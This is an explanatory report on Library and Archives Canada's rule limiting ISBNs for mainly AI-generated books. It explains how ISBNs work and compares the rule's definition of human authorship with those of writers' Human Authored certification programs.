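# Library and Archives Canada's limits on ISBNs for AI-created books

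## What an ISBN is and how Canadian publishers get one

Library and Archives Canada (LAC) is the federal institution that keeps the country's published heritage. It also runs ISBN Canada, which gives English-language publishers in Canada free International Standard Book Numbers (ISBNs), the 13-digit numbers that appear with the barcode on the back of most books. In October 2026, news outlets reported that LAC had begun requiring whoever registers to declare that a human wrote the book, and limiting how many ISBNs it gives for works made mainly by artificial intelligence. The effect of these rules depends first on what an ISBN does, which is less than its official look suggests.

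An ISBN identifies one edition of one book in one format. The hardback, paperback and EPUB of the same novel each have a different ISBN, and a revised edition needs new ones. The system grew out of a numbering scheme that J. Whitaker & Sons introduced in the United Kingdom in 1967, when publishers and distributors were starting to process orders by computer and wanted a short, unambiguous code to type in. It became an international standard in 1970, and more than 160 countries now use it.

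The International ISBN Agency, the London body that oversees the national agencies, insists that an ISBN belongs to a product and never to a text. Its *ISBN Users' Manual* (2017) uses Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* as an example. Each format of the novel can have an ISBN, but the novel as a piece of writing cannot. LAC's condition on AI therefore ties a product number to a fact about the text, which the ISBN system was not designed to record.

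An ISBN does not protect copyright, make a product a book for legal or tax purposes, or certify quality or authorship. The publisher must report the title, format, language, imprint, publisher, country and publication date for each ISBN, but the International ISBN Agency makes the contributor's name optional. ISBN Canada does much the same. Library and Archives Canada's *Account instructions* (2025) mentions authors' names only as a detail that publishers may add in a notes box, like the page count and dimensions. A record can therefore be complete and correct without naming an author.

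### The thirteen digits

In 2023 the federal department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada published *Consultation on copyright in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, a paper about copyright and AI that produces text or images in response to instructions. Its catalogue record gives the ISBN as 9780660682495, or 978-0-660-68249-5 with hyphens. Library and Archives Canada's blog post *ISBNs and ISMNs* breaks down the ISBN of another federal publication that starts with the same digits, so the parts of this one are easy to identify.

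The first three digits, 978, mark the product as a book within the worldwide barcode system (the other prefix in use is 979). The 0 is the registration group, which represents a country or language area. English-speaking areas use 0 and 1, and French-speaking areas use 2. The 660 identifies the publisher, here the Government of Canada. The digits 68249 identify this publication in this format, and the final 5 is a check digit.

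The length of the publisher code in an ISBN depends on how many titles the publisher expects to issue. The prefix, a one-digit group code and the check digit leave eight digits for the publisher code and the title number. The federal government has a three-digit publisher code, which leaves five digits for titles, enough for 100,000 ISBNs. A small press that asks for ten ISBNs gets a seven-digit publisher code and one digit for titles.

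The check digit comes from the other twelve. Multiply them by 1 and 3 in turn and add up the results. In the consultation paper's number, the digits multiplied by 1 are 9, 8, 6, 0, 8 and 4, which add up to 35. The digits multiplied by 3 are 7, 0, 6, 6, 2 and 9. They add up to 30, and three times 30 is 90, so the whole sum is 125. The check digit is whatever brings that sum up to a multiple of 10, in this case 5, for a total of 130. (If the sum is already a multiple of 10, the check digit is 0.)

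The check digit catches any error in a single digit, because changing one digit shifts the total by some amount from 1 to 9, or by three times that amount, and neither can be a multiple of 10. It misses a swap of two adjacent digits that differ by exactly 5, because the swap shifts the total by exactly 10. The 4 and the 9 near the end of the consultation paper's number are such a pair, so 9780660682945 also passes the test. The test only guards against typing errors. Anyone can compute a valid check digit for an invented number, so a number that passes may never have come from an agency.

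### Who gives out the numbers

In Canada, the agency that issues ISBNs depends on the publisher's language and sector. ISBN Canada serves English-language publishers located in the country, according to Library and Archives Canada's *Statement of use*. Publishers that work only in French go to Bibliothèque et Archives nationales du Québec (BAnQ), Quebec's national library, which has been an ISBN agency since 1979. Federal departments have their own office, described in Government of Canada Publications' *Apply for an International Standard Book Number and catalogue number*.

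A Canadian publisher's ISBNs depend on the publisher's language group, not the language of each book. According to BAnQ's *Guide sur l'utilisation de l'ISBN* (2021), a publisher that works in several languages, including French, chooses its language group when it first applies. If it chooses French, all its books carry 978-2 numbers, including those in English. Some English-language books from Canadian publishers are therefore not registered through ISBN Canada, and a condition that LAC sets for its own registrants does not apply to them.

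BAnQ's numbers are also free and come in blocks of 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. The international system lets agencies charge enough to recover their costs, so ISBNs are not free everywhere. BookNet Canada, the non-profit that looks after data standards for the Canadian book trade, calls the process "easy and even better, it's free" in its guide *ISBNs*. The drawback is that, without a price, only the agency's own rules can deter someone who wants thousands of numbers.

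A new publisher must first open an account, which it does only once. According to Library and Archives Canada's *Apply for an ISBN account* (2026), the publisher accepts the statement of use, fills in a form about its business and waits for staff to review it. By June 2026, the review took about two months because of a backlog. The publisher's name and contact details are listed publicly in a Canadian directory and an international one, and a publisher who objects to this cannot get ISBNs.

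After approval, the publisher gets a username, a password and a publisher prefix. It can then assign its own ISBNs by opening an online logbook, clicking a button and filling in the required fields. No one at LAC looks at the book during this process. Each format needs its own ISBN, and ISBN Canada treats hardcover and softcover, colour and black-and-white, and EPUB, MOBI, Kobo and PDF files as separate formats. A novel published in hardcover, softcover, EPUB and PDF therefore needs four ISBNs.

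When the block runs out, the publisher requests another in a size that suits its plans. LAC aims to review these requests within ten working days. The International ISBN Agency lets an agency give a new publisher fewer numbers than it requested if the publisher's likely output is uncertain, so some rationing was part of the system well before concerns about AI arose. A publisher can never reuse an ISBN for another book, even if it assigned the number by mistake, and cannot transfer spare numbers to anyone else.

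### Who and what qualifies

*About ISBNs*, the Library and Archives Canada (LAC) page that now includes a paragraph on AI, sets out who is eligible. Self-publishing authors must be physically in Canada. A company must have its main place of business and at least 75% of its employees there. LAC can ask for proof of address, identity or publishing operations, and it can audit publishers and cut off those that misuse the service.

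Publishers also confirm that they have the legal right to publish the work, that it will be available to the Canadian public on publication, and that they will give LAC its copies under legal deposit. They may not sell or share their ISBNs, or open several profiles to get around the limits.

The product must also qualify. Books, pamphlets, audiobooks, ebooks, graphic novels, maps and educational posters are eligible. Ineligible products include crossword and sudoku books, colouring books without significant text, calendars, tarot cards, and what LAC calls low-content products, such as planners, diaries, logbooks and notebooks. Many of these look like books, and bookshops sell them alongside books. LAC excludes them because of their contents, which anyone can check by opening a copy, but it is much harder to tell how the text of a finished book was produced.

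### What depends on having one

Publishing a book in Canada does not require an ISBN, as BAnQ points out. The reasons for getting one are mostly commercial. The book trade orders and distributes books mainly by ISBN, shops need it at the till, and sales figures are compiled under it. Since 2007 the ISBN has been the same as the barcode number, so scanning the back cover identifies the edition. According to the International ISBN Agency's *ISBN FAQs*, people will assume that a book without an ISBN in the trade's listings does not exist, and those who know it does may not bother with an order they have to process by hand.

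Publishers also need an ISBN to take part in Cataloguing in Publication, the programme that prepares a book's catalogue entry for libraries before the book is published. Quebec exempts certain kinds of books from its sales tax if they have an ISBN. According to *How to get an ISBN*, from Quebec's copyright-licensing collective Copibec, authors and publishers also need ISBNs to receive some of the collective's payments.

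For many writers the more important payment is the Public Lending Right, under which the Canada Council for the Arts pays authors whose books are in public libraries. The Public Lending Right Program's *Register Titles, Editions or Formats* limits registration to titles from the last five years with a new 13-digit ISBN. The program uses the number to look for the book in library collections, and an audiobook without one cannot be registered. A title stays eligible for up to 25 years, but drops out sooner if five annual searches in a row fail to find it. A print book and its ebook count as one title, and an audiobook counts as another. Each author can register at most 20 new titles a year, so someone who produced hundreds could register only a small part of them.

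Many books are sold without ISBNs. Amazon gives each Kindle ebook its own identifier, the ASIN (Amazon Standard Identification Number), and sells the file only through its own store. The International ISBN Agency accepts that a publisher may not need to assign an ISBN to a format if only one retailer sells it and that retailer does not ask for ISBNs. The publisher may still want one to track sales or have the book listed in outside databases.

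Self-publishers can also get an ISBN from the platform they publish on. Jane Friedman, who writes about the publishing business, notes that Amazon's Expanded Distribution service, which offers its authors' books to other sellers, requires an ISBN, but that Amazon will supply one to authors who have none. Databases are then likely to list the platform as the publisher, and an author who leaves the platform needs a new ISBN. The International ISBN Agency advises against using platform ISBNs for that reason. If LAC refused an author an ISBN, the author would therefore find it harder to get the book into bookshops and libraries independently, but could still sell it and might still get an ISBN from a platform.

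### Legal deposit

Separately from the ISBN system, the Government of Canada's *Library and Archives of Canada Act* (2004) requires anyone who publishes in Canada to send LAC two copies of each publication, at their own expense, within seven days of making it available. Each edition and format counts as a separate publication. Failing to send the copies is an offence punishable by a fine, but a court cannot jail anyone for not paying it.

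The Government of Canada's *Legal Deposit of Publications Regulations* (2006) relax this requirement for some publications. Publishers need to deposit only one copy if they made fewer than 100 or if the publication is online. If fewer than four copies of a printed work exist, the publisher has to send it to LAC only if LAC asks in writing. The same rule applies to blank books, calendars without text and colouring books without text, which overlap with the products that cannot get an ISBN.

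When Library and Archives Canada (LAC) receives two copies of a book, it writes a catalogue entry that other libraries can find, then keeps one copy for preservation and puts the other in a collection for public use. It accepts ebooks as EPUB and PDF files. LAC's *Deposit digital publications* rules out Kindle files and files with a digital lock, so an author who sells only on Kindle has to supply another version.

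Legal deposit involves some judgement of the book itself, unlike the ISBN procedure. In *About legal deposit*, Library and Archives Canada (LAC) asks that books show signs of editing, with few typographical errors, and says it does not usually take material that lacks a distinct title or a specific author or authoring body. But the Act's deposit requirement covers publications of every sort, with or without an ISBN. A publisher that runs out of ISBNs for its AI-made books and sells them in Canada without any must still deposit copies with LAC.

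## What Library and Archives Canada's rule on AI says

Library and Archives Canada (LAC) sets out its rule on AI in a four-sentence paragraph on its *About ISBNs* page. LAC says that anyone who registers with ISBN Canada thereby declares that the publication "was written by a human author". It allows AI "only for limited support tasks", such as brainstorming, grammar checks and formatting. It caps the number of ISBNs it gives for works "whose content is primarily generated by AI (text, illustration, translation)". It warns that it is still reviewing its policy and may change the guidance.

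### What a registrant declares

Registering counts as making the declaration, so the rule as worded doesn't require anyone to answer a question about a particular book. The publisher makes the declaration, whoever the author is. A self-publishing author knows how the book was written, but a publishing house is vouching for someone else's work. In *Publishers rely on trust, not tech, to ensure books aren't AI-generated*, McGrath (2026) reported for The Canadian Press that some Canadian houses rely largely on the author's word because they have no dependable way to detect AI writing.

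It is less clear when a publisher makes the declaration. A publisher opens an account once and may then get ISBNs through it for decades. If "registering" means opening the account, a new press is making a promise about books that nobody has written yet. If it means entering each book in the online logbook, the press makes the declaration again for every title. The second meaning is more sensible, and it fits the singular "your publication" in LAC's wording. But the separate terms that publishers confirm when they request ISBNs don't mention AI. They cover matters such as the right to publish the book and the ban on selling ISBNs.

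Publishers that registered before the paragraph appeared did so without declaring anything about authorship, and LAC does not explain whether it now treats them as having made a declaration. The cap is easier to apply to them because it limits how many ISBNs LAC gives out, regardless of when a publisher joined.

The list of permitted uses is open-ended because "such as" introduces examples. A publisher could reasonably argue that using AI to compile an index is also limited support. Having AI draft chapters clearly goes beyond limited support. Many common uses fall between these two, which raises the question of what makes a book human-written.

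The rule also leaves a gap between books made with limited AI support and books that are primarily AI-generated. Suppose a cook writes 150 pages of a 200-page cookbook and has AI write the other 50. That is more than limited support, so the book breaks the condition on permitted uses. But the cook wrote most of it, so it is not one of the primarily AI-generated books for which LAC limits the number of ISBNs. Read literally, the rule gives this book no way to get an ISBN, while a book written entirely by AI might get one. LAC is very unlikely to have intended this. It was probably thinking of authors who use a little software help and people who turn out books by machine, and did not provide for anyone in between.

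### Whether an AI-written book can get an ISBN

The bigger problem is that the declaration seems to exclude AI-written books altogether, yet LAC also limits the number of ISBNs they can get. For example, a self-publisher in Halifax might have AI write a travel guide to Nova Scotia and want to follow the rules. She would need two ISBNs to sell it as a paperback and an EPUB.

If the declaration decides the question, she cannot truthfully register and gets no ISBNs. But the cap would then have almost no purpose, since there would be no AI-written books to ration. AI-generated books are also missing from LAC's list of ineligible products, which is detailed enough to include oracle cards, mugs and search engines.

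If the cap is the rule that decides her case, she can have some ISBNs, and two might be too few for the cap to affect her. This reading gives the sentence about quantity a purpose. But to get the ISBNs she has to register, and by registering she declares that a person wrote the guide, which is false. LAC doesn't describe any other way to get them, such as a form where she could disclose what the AI did.

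The two sentences can both hold if they apply to different parts of a book, but this reading doesn't account for text, which LAC lists ahead of illustration and translation. An author who writes a children's story and generates the pictures with AI can truthfully declare that a human wrote it, and the cap can still apply because of the illustrations. The same is true when a publisher uses AI to translate a human author's Portuguese novel into English.

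They can also both hold if they apply at different times. A press might open its account with a human-written book, declare truthfully, and request ISBNs for AI-written books some years later. That works for a press that publishes both kinds of book, but not for the woman in Halifax, whose only book is the travel guide.

The rule is best read as rationing ISBNs, despite the awkward declaration, and journalists have read it that way. According to *Canada Limits ISBN Allocations for Books Made Mainly With AI* (2026), from the business news site EconoTimes, LAC has put conditions on access to ISBNs without making every AI-assisted book ineligible. Maureen Avis, who writes a newsletter about AI and writing, likewise describes a cap on mainly machine-generated books. Their agreement is only weak support for this reading, because they were interpreting the same few lines.

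An honest applicant would do best to contact ISBN Canada before registering. Library and Archives Canada invites anyone who disagrees with its statement of use to phone or write, though that statement deals with the public listing of publishers' names and addresses. An applicant who explains that AI wrote her book may get fewer numbers than she asked for, or none, while someone with a similar book who doesn't mention AI gets the usual block. Avis (2026) makes this objection in *Receipts, Please*, arguing that an unsupported declaration restrains only those who would have told the truth anyway.

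### What LAC can do to enforce it

Library and Archives Canada (LAC) has broad powers over everyone who uses its ISBN service, and it can use some of them without suspecting anything. It may limit the number or frequency of ISBNs it assigns, ask a publisher to justify large or repeated requests, and audit how the publisher has used its numbers. Publishers agree to provide records within a reasonable time when LAC asks for them.

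LAC may also deny or reduce a request if the way a publisher uses ISBNs "suggests misuse", and may restrict access if it has identified misuse. It may refuse or suspend an account if the holder does not follow the terms. It also reserves the power to suspend access to ISBN services, and states no condition for doing so.

LAC could therefore limit ISBNs for AI-made books without a rule about AI. If someone asked for 1,000 ISBNs in March and another 1,000 in May, LAC could ask what the books were and grant 50, whether or not AI had written them. The AI paragraph serves mainly to notify publishers of AI-made books that they should expect such questions and limits.

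Whether a false declaration counts as misuse is less clear, because LAC doesn't define the word. Publishers agree that the information they provide is accurate, complete and current, and a false statement about authorship would seem to breach that. But this requirement is among the conditions for a publisher's profile, and the AI paragraph comes much later on the page, after the list of ineligible products. If LAC suspended a publisher over an AI-written book, the publisher could argue that it had broken none of the listed terms, and LAC could reply that it may suspend access anyway.

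These powers are much better suited to catching large numbers of books than to establishing who wrote one of them. An audit might show that a one-person press had assigned ISBNs to 400 full-length titles in a year, far more than one person could write, but it would not show who wrote the only novel from a press that had requested ten ISBNs. LAC can ask for supporting documents, and an author might offer drafts, notes or correspondence with an editor, but LAC does not specify what would count as proof that a human wrote a book.

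The ban on multiple profiles matters because accounts are free. If LAC allowed each publisher ten numbers for AI-made books, someone with ten accounts could get a hundred. The ban also covers using third parties to avoid the limits. Staff can check identities when they review new accounts, so they might notice if the same person registers twice. A group of friends who each registered in their own name would be harder to spot.

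### What LAC has not specified

LAC has not published the size of the cap or how it is counted, so it might apply per publisher, per year or per request. These details make a large difference because each format of a book needs its own ISBN. Under a cap of four, for example, a publisher could issue four AI-made ebooks in one format each, or one title in four formats.

Keeping the number private has some merit. A publisher that knew the cap was, say, 20 could request 19 without attracting attention. LAC may also want to decide case by case while its review continues. But a small press cannot plan its list around a limit it does not know, and it cannot tell whether LAC is treating it the same as its competitors.

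LAC also offers no test for "primarily". The word could refer to the share of words or pages that AI produced, or to how much of the work a person did. These measures can give different answers for the same book. Someone might spend three months prompting, selecting and rearranging text but write only a few sentences of it. That book would be almost entirely AI-generated by word count, even though a person put a good deal of labour into it.

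LAC has no penalty specific to AI. EconoTimes notes that LAC does not present its general powers as a punishment for using AI or describe a separate process for checking AI use. A publisher that neglects legal deposit can be fined, but the worst consequence LAC sets out for falsely declaring human authorship is losing access to a free service.

The terms do not include an appeal, which could matter even to people who have never used AI. For example, a romance novelist who writes eight short books a year and sells each in four formats needs 32 ISBNs annually, and a clerk might suspect that a machine produced the books. She would have to persuade LAC otherwise without knowing what it counts as evidence.

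Some of these gaps may exist because the rule is provisional. LAC calls it guidance and gives no date for the end of its review.

### When the rule took effect

Global News' *Library and Archives Canada cracking down on AI books amid copyright threats* (2026), published around 22 October, drew public attention to the rule and described LAC's ISBN policy as "recently updated". LAC had last modified the *About ISBNs* page on 9 October, which EconoTimes treats as the date of the guidance.

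A modification date shows only that LAC changed something on the page that day. It might have added the whole AI paragraph, reworded one sentence of it, or corrected an unrelated line. A search index also provides some evidence that the rule started earlier, as it dates a copy of the page with the same AI paragraph to 23 September 2025. If that date were right, the rule would have been more than a year old when the press reported it.

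The index's dates are unreliable, though. It dates Library and Archives Canada's *Updates*, a list of the institution's announcements, to April 2026, but the list includes two announcements from October 2026. The index's dates evidently do not show when a page's text was last changed, so the September 2025 date does not prove that the AI paragraph existed then.

LAC's list of announcements, which runs from January 2024 to 30 October 2026, does not confirm either date because it has no item about ISBNs or AI. It has no items between 22 September 2026, when LAC announced a new tool for exporting catalogue data, and 20 October, when it posted a notice about scholarship awards. If LAC did bring in the rule on 9 October, it did not announce it there.

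The list of links at the top of the *About ISBNs* page leads to every section except the one on AI, which suggests that LAC added that section after finishing the rest of the page. LAC first issued the page on 29 July 2025, so the rule appeared there between that day and 9 October 2026. A dated copy from the months between would narrow the range. Without one, October 2026 is a reasonable date for the news about the rule but only a probable date for the rule itself.

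### Who wanted the rule, and why

LAC gives no reason for the rule on the page that contains it. A Global News headline links the rule to threats to copyright, but the headline is not evidence of LAC's motives, and an ISBN gives no copyright protection.

Library and Archives Canada may also have wanted to reduce pressure on the service. In a notice, it attributed its backlog of account applications to "a large number of requests that require extra processing". Such a backlog would give it good reason to discourage people who want numbers in bulk. However, the notice does not mention AI, and the requests could need extra processing for other reasons, such as doubts about whether applicants are in Canada.

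The rule does not seem to come from a general dislike of AI. *AI is here and LAC is ready*, Library and Archives Canada's strategy for its own work, calls AI a "transformative opportunity", and LAC plans to use it to make its collections easier to search. One part of the strategy is about building trust in information. A rule on who wrote a book would fit there, though this is a guess, and LAC has not given it as a motive.

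The clearest support for the rule came from the Canadian Authors Association, a writers' group founded in 1921 to defend authors' rights. According to Avis, it lobbied for the change. It had been campaigning on AI for some time, mostly with other aims. Press releases from the Canadian Authors Association (2024) show that in January of that year it joined other book-industry bodies in arguing that copyright belongs to human creators and that Canada should not extend it to AI-generated products. That spring it was one of ten organisations that met parliamentarians and officials in Ottawa. The organisations together represented more than 300 publishers and over 10,000 creators, and they displayed some of the Canadian books that technology companies had used without consent to train AI.

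The ten organisations wanted those companies to pay for licences and disclose what they train on, and they opposed any new exceptions to copyright. These demands concern what goes into AI systems, and most of them need action from the government or Parliament. The association had little success there, and in April 2024 it complained that the federal budget had once again done nothing to repair copyright law. The ISBN rule, which deals with the books that come out of AI systems, is a much smaller goal but a much easier one to achieve, because LAC could adopt it by editing a web page.

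The association, which had asked for the rule, seems to see it the same way. It welcomed the policy as "only a first step", according to EconoTimes, which takes the quote from Global News. It also asked how the declaration would be "monitored and verified" and what would happen to people who made it falsely. Avis wrote that there was no answer by 25 October. The Association of Canadian Publishers, whose members would have to make the declaration, opposes the use of AI to replace human creative work.

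### Publishers outside the rule

The rule applies only to those who register with ISBN Canada, so a federal department that had AI draft a report would not make this declaration, and neither would publishers that get their ISBNs from BAnQ. EconoTimes and Avis do not mention a similar rule at BAnQ. BAnQ's current ISBN guide, the seventh edition, dates from 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release, and BAnQ may have set a condition on AI since then.

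Because of this division, LAC's declaration would not have covered the book in that month's best-known Canadian dispute over AI authorship. Les Éditions du Boréal, a Montreal publisher that publishes in French, dropped the novelist Thélyson Orélien after an analysis of his files pointed to AI use in his first novel. He denies writing it with AI.

The division might also let some publishers avoid the cap. A new bilingual publisher can choose to get all its ISBNs from BAnQ, and AI translation makes it cheap to add a French title or two to an English list. Unless BAnQ has its own rule, a publisher of AI-written books in English could therefore get its ISBNs there.

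## What counts as a book written by a human author

LAC's AI paragraph relies on three ideas without defining them: a human author, AI as a support tool, and content that comes primarily from AI. Each concerns a different question, so they are not points on a single scale from no AI to all AI. "Written by a human author" is about who produced the text, the list of support tasks is about what kind of work the AI did, and "primarily generated" is about how much of the book the AI produced. For example, a novelist could have AI check the grammar of every sentence in a 900-page novel and still be using it only for support, whereas having it write a two-page letter for one character would go beyond support.

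According to Jane Friedman's *AI appears likely to grow the market for translated works*, most traditional publishers draw an ethical and legal line between AI that writes a book from scratch and AI that supports writing, editing and publishing. She then asks where translation belongs. It fits awkwardly because an AI translator produces every word of the new text, but a person has already written the book.

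### What "primarily" could measure

Measuring authorship by the share of words gives different answers depending on when one counts. If AI drafts a 60,000-word novel and the author replaces 35,000 of the words, AI wrote the whole draft but only about 42% of the finished book, so the novel would count as slightly more than half human-written. A book would also count as half human-written if someone only swapped every second word for a synonym. Counting words doesn't work for a picture book either, because there is no sensible way to add 500 words to 15 paintings.

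Authorship could also be judged by who supplied the ideas, although supplying ideas doesn't usually make someone an author. By this measure, a retired nurse who tells an AI system her life story is the author of the resulting memoir because she supplied everything that matters in it, even if she didn't write a sentence. Judged by word count, the book would be the machine's. But if a man describes a plot to a friend who then writes the novel, the friend is the novel's author.

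A third is control over the final wording. Avis describes an essay by Peter Ayolov, who argues that generative AI separates jobs that one person used to do, so that a machine can supply the sentences while the writer keeps the judgement and the responsibility. Someone who reads ten versions of a paragraph, throws out nine and revises the tenth is doing some of an author's work, but so is a good editor, whose name doesn't go on the cover. Control is also hard to measure, because a sentence the author weighed for an hour can look the same as one she skimmed and left alone.

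Library and Archives Canada's (LAC's) examples suggest that it cares most about who produced the words and pictures. LAC allows brainstorming with AI, so AI may supply at least some of the ideas. It also treats translation as something that can be "primarily generated by AI", which makes sense only if what matters is who chose the words, because a translator's ideas nearly always come from someone else. The most natural test is therefore whether AI produced more than half of the finished text, with some separate judgement about pictures, but this is an inference from three words in brackets.

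### The Human Authored programs

Writers' organisations have had to write fuller definitions because they ask authors to sign them. The Authors Guild, which represents writers in the United States, started a certification program called Human Authored for its members in January 2025 and opened it in March 2026 to anyone with a book published in the country. The Society of Authors launched a British version the same month, and more than 1,400 authors had registered over 2,000 books by September, according to *Human Authored* (Dillon, 2026).

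The Writers' Union of Canada launched its own version in late November 2026, about a month after the press reported LAC's rule. In *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (2026), a post in the newsletter The Book (and Bird) Room, the Union's head, John Degen, recalls that authors had made close to a hundred registrations by the morning after the launch.

Only members of The Writers' Union of Canada can take part in its Human Authored program. The Union's *Human Authored Program* explains that the author registers each title separately, gives its ISBN or Amazon number, and makes a legal declaration. The author may then put the program's logo on the back cover or copyright page. The book must date from 2020 or later, because the Union considers that machine-written books hardly existed before then. The Union's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the book must have a single author, which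 for now rules out co-written books and anthologies. The Union won't advise authors on whether a particular book qualifies, so they must judge for themselves from what they know of how they wrote it.

In the declaration, the author affirms that the text is her "own intellectual creation", made through her skill, labour and judgment. She also affirms that no generative AI model produced it, which the Union explains as production "by the use of AI prompts". She may use AI for spelling, grammar, research, brainstorming, outlining and anything else that doesn't generate text. The second affirmation is stricter than the first, because someone who spent months prompting a model and arranging its output could claim skill, labour and judgment but couldn't say that the text didn't come from prompts.

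The American definition allows slightly more AI-written text. The Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* requires that one or more human beings fully authored the text, but tolerates a "de minimis" (trifling) amount from AI. The Guild allows editing software that only corrects errors, but not software that adds text or appreciably changes it. An author who has AI rewrite full sentences loses the certification. A novelist who kept one AI-written sentence in 300 pages could probably still sign the American agreement, but not the Canadian declaration if it is read strictly, although the Union seems very unlikely to pursue her over it.

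The Guild's program is easier to join. Writers who haven't published yet can certify a book, and so can co-authors if each of them signs. Members pay nothing, while non-members pay $10 a title and prove their identity, according to the Authors Guild's *Human Authored Certification*. Each certified book gets a number in a searchable public database.

Both organisations allow much less AI-written text than LAC does before its cap applies. The cookbook with 50 AI-written pages out of 200 isn't subject to the cap but can't carry either mark. The difference makes some sense, because an author who can't use a voluntary logo loses a selling point, while one who can't get an ISBN will have trouble reaching bookshops.

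LAC's rule covers text, illustration and translation, while the Canadian mark covers only text. An illustrated book can carry the mark if it has some printed text, but the author's declaration applies only to the words. Neither LAC nor the Union mentions audiobook narration. LAC's limit therefore doesn't seem to apply to a human-written novel read by a synthetic voice, even though LAC issues ISBNs for audiobooks. The Guild treats a narration as a separate work that needs its own certification.

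### Hard cases

The three definitions agree about novels written by a person unaided and novels generated entirely by a chatbot, but they are less consistent about books in between.

| Book | LAC's rule | Canadian mark | US mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human story, AI pictures | Human-written, but the cap may apply | Yes, for the text | Yes, for the text, if the cover isn't AI art |
| Human novel, lightly corrected AI translation | Cap probably applies | Not for the translation | Not for the translation |
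| Dictated memoir that AI turned into prose | Cap probably applies | No | No |
| AI draft rewritten line by line | Unclear | Probably not | Depends on what survives |
| Human text from an AI outline | Probably human-written | Yes | Only if the outline was very general |
| Ghostwritten book | Human-written | Only if the ghostwriter declares it | Yes, if the ghostwriter signs |

The Union will let the author of a children's story with AI pictures put its logo on the back, even though the pictures may make the book subject to LAC's cap. The logo would be accurate, but a parent could wrongly assume it applies to the pictures. The Society of Authors hopes to extend the British scheme to illustrated works, which might eventually address this. The Guild doesn't allow its mark on AI-generated cover art because it says this goes against the spirit of the program, but its FAQ doesn't cover pictures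 inside the book.

**AI translation.** Lisa Quinn, president of the Association of Canadian Publishers, says in the Canadian Press article *How Canadian publishers are pushing back against AI* (2026) that AI is a broad term and that there is nuance in how people use assistive tools. As the article relays her example, a translator's use of AI to help understand a sentence is radically different from having generative AI translate a complex work. Most people would agree, but the examples differ both in whether AI helps someone understand text or produces it, and in whether it handles a single sentence or a whole book.

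The Union's declaration judges AI use by the kind of task, while LAC's cap limits the amount. Suppose a translator asks AI to explain every difficult sentence in a novel, then translates them herself. All three definitions should accept this extensive use because the AI writes none of the text. If she instead has AI translate one sentence and keeps the result, the Guild would consider that trivial, but the Union's declaration, read strictly, wouldn't allow it. One sentence would fall under LAC's cap, though translation isn't clearly one of its "limited support tasks".

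A full AI translation with light corrections fails on both counts. The Union lets translators certify their translations separately from the original, but most of the words in this one came from a machine. The novelist could still certify the original, and the Guild's rules might allow an edition of the translation to mention that certification if it made clear that the mark belonged to the original novel.

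The Markup's *Are AI models advanced enough to translate literature?* (2025) quotes an estimate that working from automated output can cut a book's translation from several months to several weeks, which could let a small press publish many more foreign novels. In a 2024 Society of Authors survey that The Markup cites, more than a third of translators said they had already lost work to generative tools, so it isn't surprising that writers' groups want a definition that excludes these translations.

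Whether a dictated memoir counts as written by a human depends largely on what the software does with the recordings. If it only transcribes them, the speaker has written the book, just as people have long written books by dictating to secretaries. If it turns forty hours of talk into twelve organized chapters, the software has composed the text, and her recordings were the prompt. Neither mark would then be available, and LAC would probably count the memoir as primarily AI-generated, although every event and opinion in it came from her. This seems harsh on someone who can't write because of illness or poor schooling. She could still use transcription, and software that adds punctuation and removes the "ums" looks more like correction than composition.

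If an author replaces every sentence of an AI draft, the finished book is entirely human-written by word count, but the order of the argument, the scenes and much of what each sentence conveys may still come from the draft. Someone who reworded another novelist's book line by line wouldn't normally call it her own creation, and there seems to be little reason to treat a machine's draft differently.

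On the other hand, rewriting can help writers think. Avis cites Lauren Berkemeyer, a marketing executive who used AI to help write a complaint about AI-sounding prose, then spent ages removing everything that sounded like AI. Berkemeyer found the editing the most useful part because it helped her work out what she thought.

The Union permits uses of AI that don't generate text, which excludes drafting, so the safer reading is that an AI draft rewritten by a person doesn't qualify. An author might reply that the declaration concerns the text of the published book, which no AI produced. The Guild looks first at how much AI wording remains, but it also objects to using AI to develop characters and plot. A rewritten cookbook might therefore qualify where a rewritten thriller wouldn't. LAC's rule doesn't address such books, which fall between limited AI support and primarily AI-generated content.

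The Authors Guild gives conflicting answers on whether a book outlined with AI can carry its Human Authored mark. Its original terms allowed AI for researching, brainstorming and outlining, and authors complained, as the Guild's *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms* acknowledges. In its FAQ, the Guild now accepts outlining and brainstorming "only at a very high level". It regards AI-made characters and plots as outside the spirit of the mark, even if no AI text appears in the book. An earlier version of the Guild's short definition listed brainstorming among the minimal uses allowed, but the current version doesn't. Yet the Guild's *Human Authored Usage Guidelines* permit outlining with no limit on detail.

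The Union's definition resembles the Guild's older wording. Suppose AI plans a detective novel in forty scenes, including the murderer, the false leads and the final twist, and a human writes all 80,000 words. The Union expressly allows outlining, so the author can probably sign, though she might hesitate to call the book her own intellectual creation. The Guild, in New York, would regard the same book as outside the spirit of its mark. Readers in both countries would see much the same Human Authored logo without knowing that it could mean different things. LAC allows AI for brainstorming, and a forty-scene plan goes well beyond that, but the author wrote the text, so the declaration would be true in its ordinary sense.

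Both organisations allow writers to use AI for research, which is what the novelist Thélyson Orélien says he used it for. If he is telling the truth, his first novel is human-written by either definition, so his dispute with his publisher is about what he did rather than how a human-written book should be defined.

LAC counts a ghostwritten book as the work of a human author because it requires only that some person wrote the book, not that the person on the cover did. If a hired writer wrote a cabinet minister's memoir, LAC doesn't ask which of them was the author. The Union's declaration covers a book "created by you as sole author", so the minister can't sign it. The ghostwriter could if she wrote all of it and belonged to the Union, but many ghostwriters agree to keep their role confidential. The Union doesn't disapprove of ghostwriting, since its website has a service for people who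 want to hire a ghostwriter. The Guild requires one or more human authors, which fits such a book more easily, but the people who wrote it still have to sign.

The minister and the woman who dictated her memoir might both talk for forty hours, read the chapters and ask for changes. Neither book would give readers the subject's own sentences. Yet he gets his ISBNs without difficulty, while she may run into the cap. The difference is that a person earned a living by writing his book. LAC's rule therefore does more to protect writing as human work than to ensure that the person named on the cover wrote the book.

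### Why draw the line at generated text

The main argument for this line is that the words are what a writer makes and what a reader reads. Thousands of novels are about a stranger who comes to town, and they differ mainly in how their authors tell the story. Mary Rasenberger, the Authors Guild's chief executive, defended its mark in these terms when it launched. In The Bookseller's *US Authors Guild launches Human Authored certification in battle against AI-generated books*, she said that authors could use AI for spell-checking or research, but that "the literary expression itself" had to come from a human mind. The Guild also argued that readers have a right to know whether a person or a machine wrote what they are reading.

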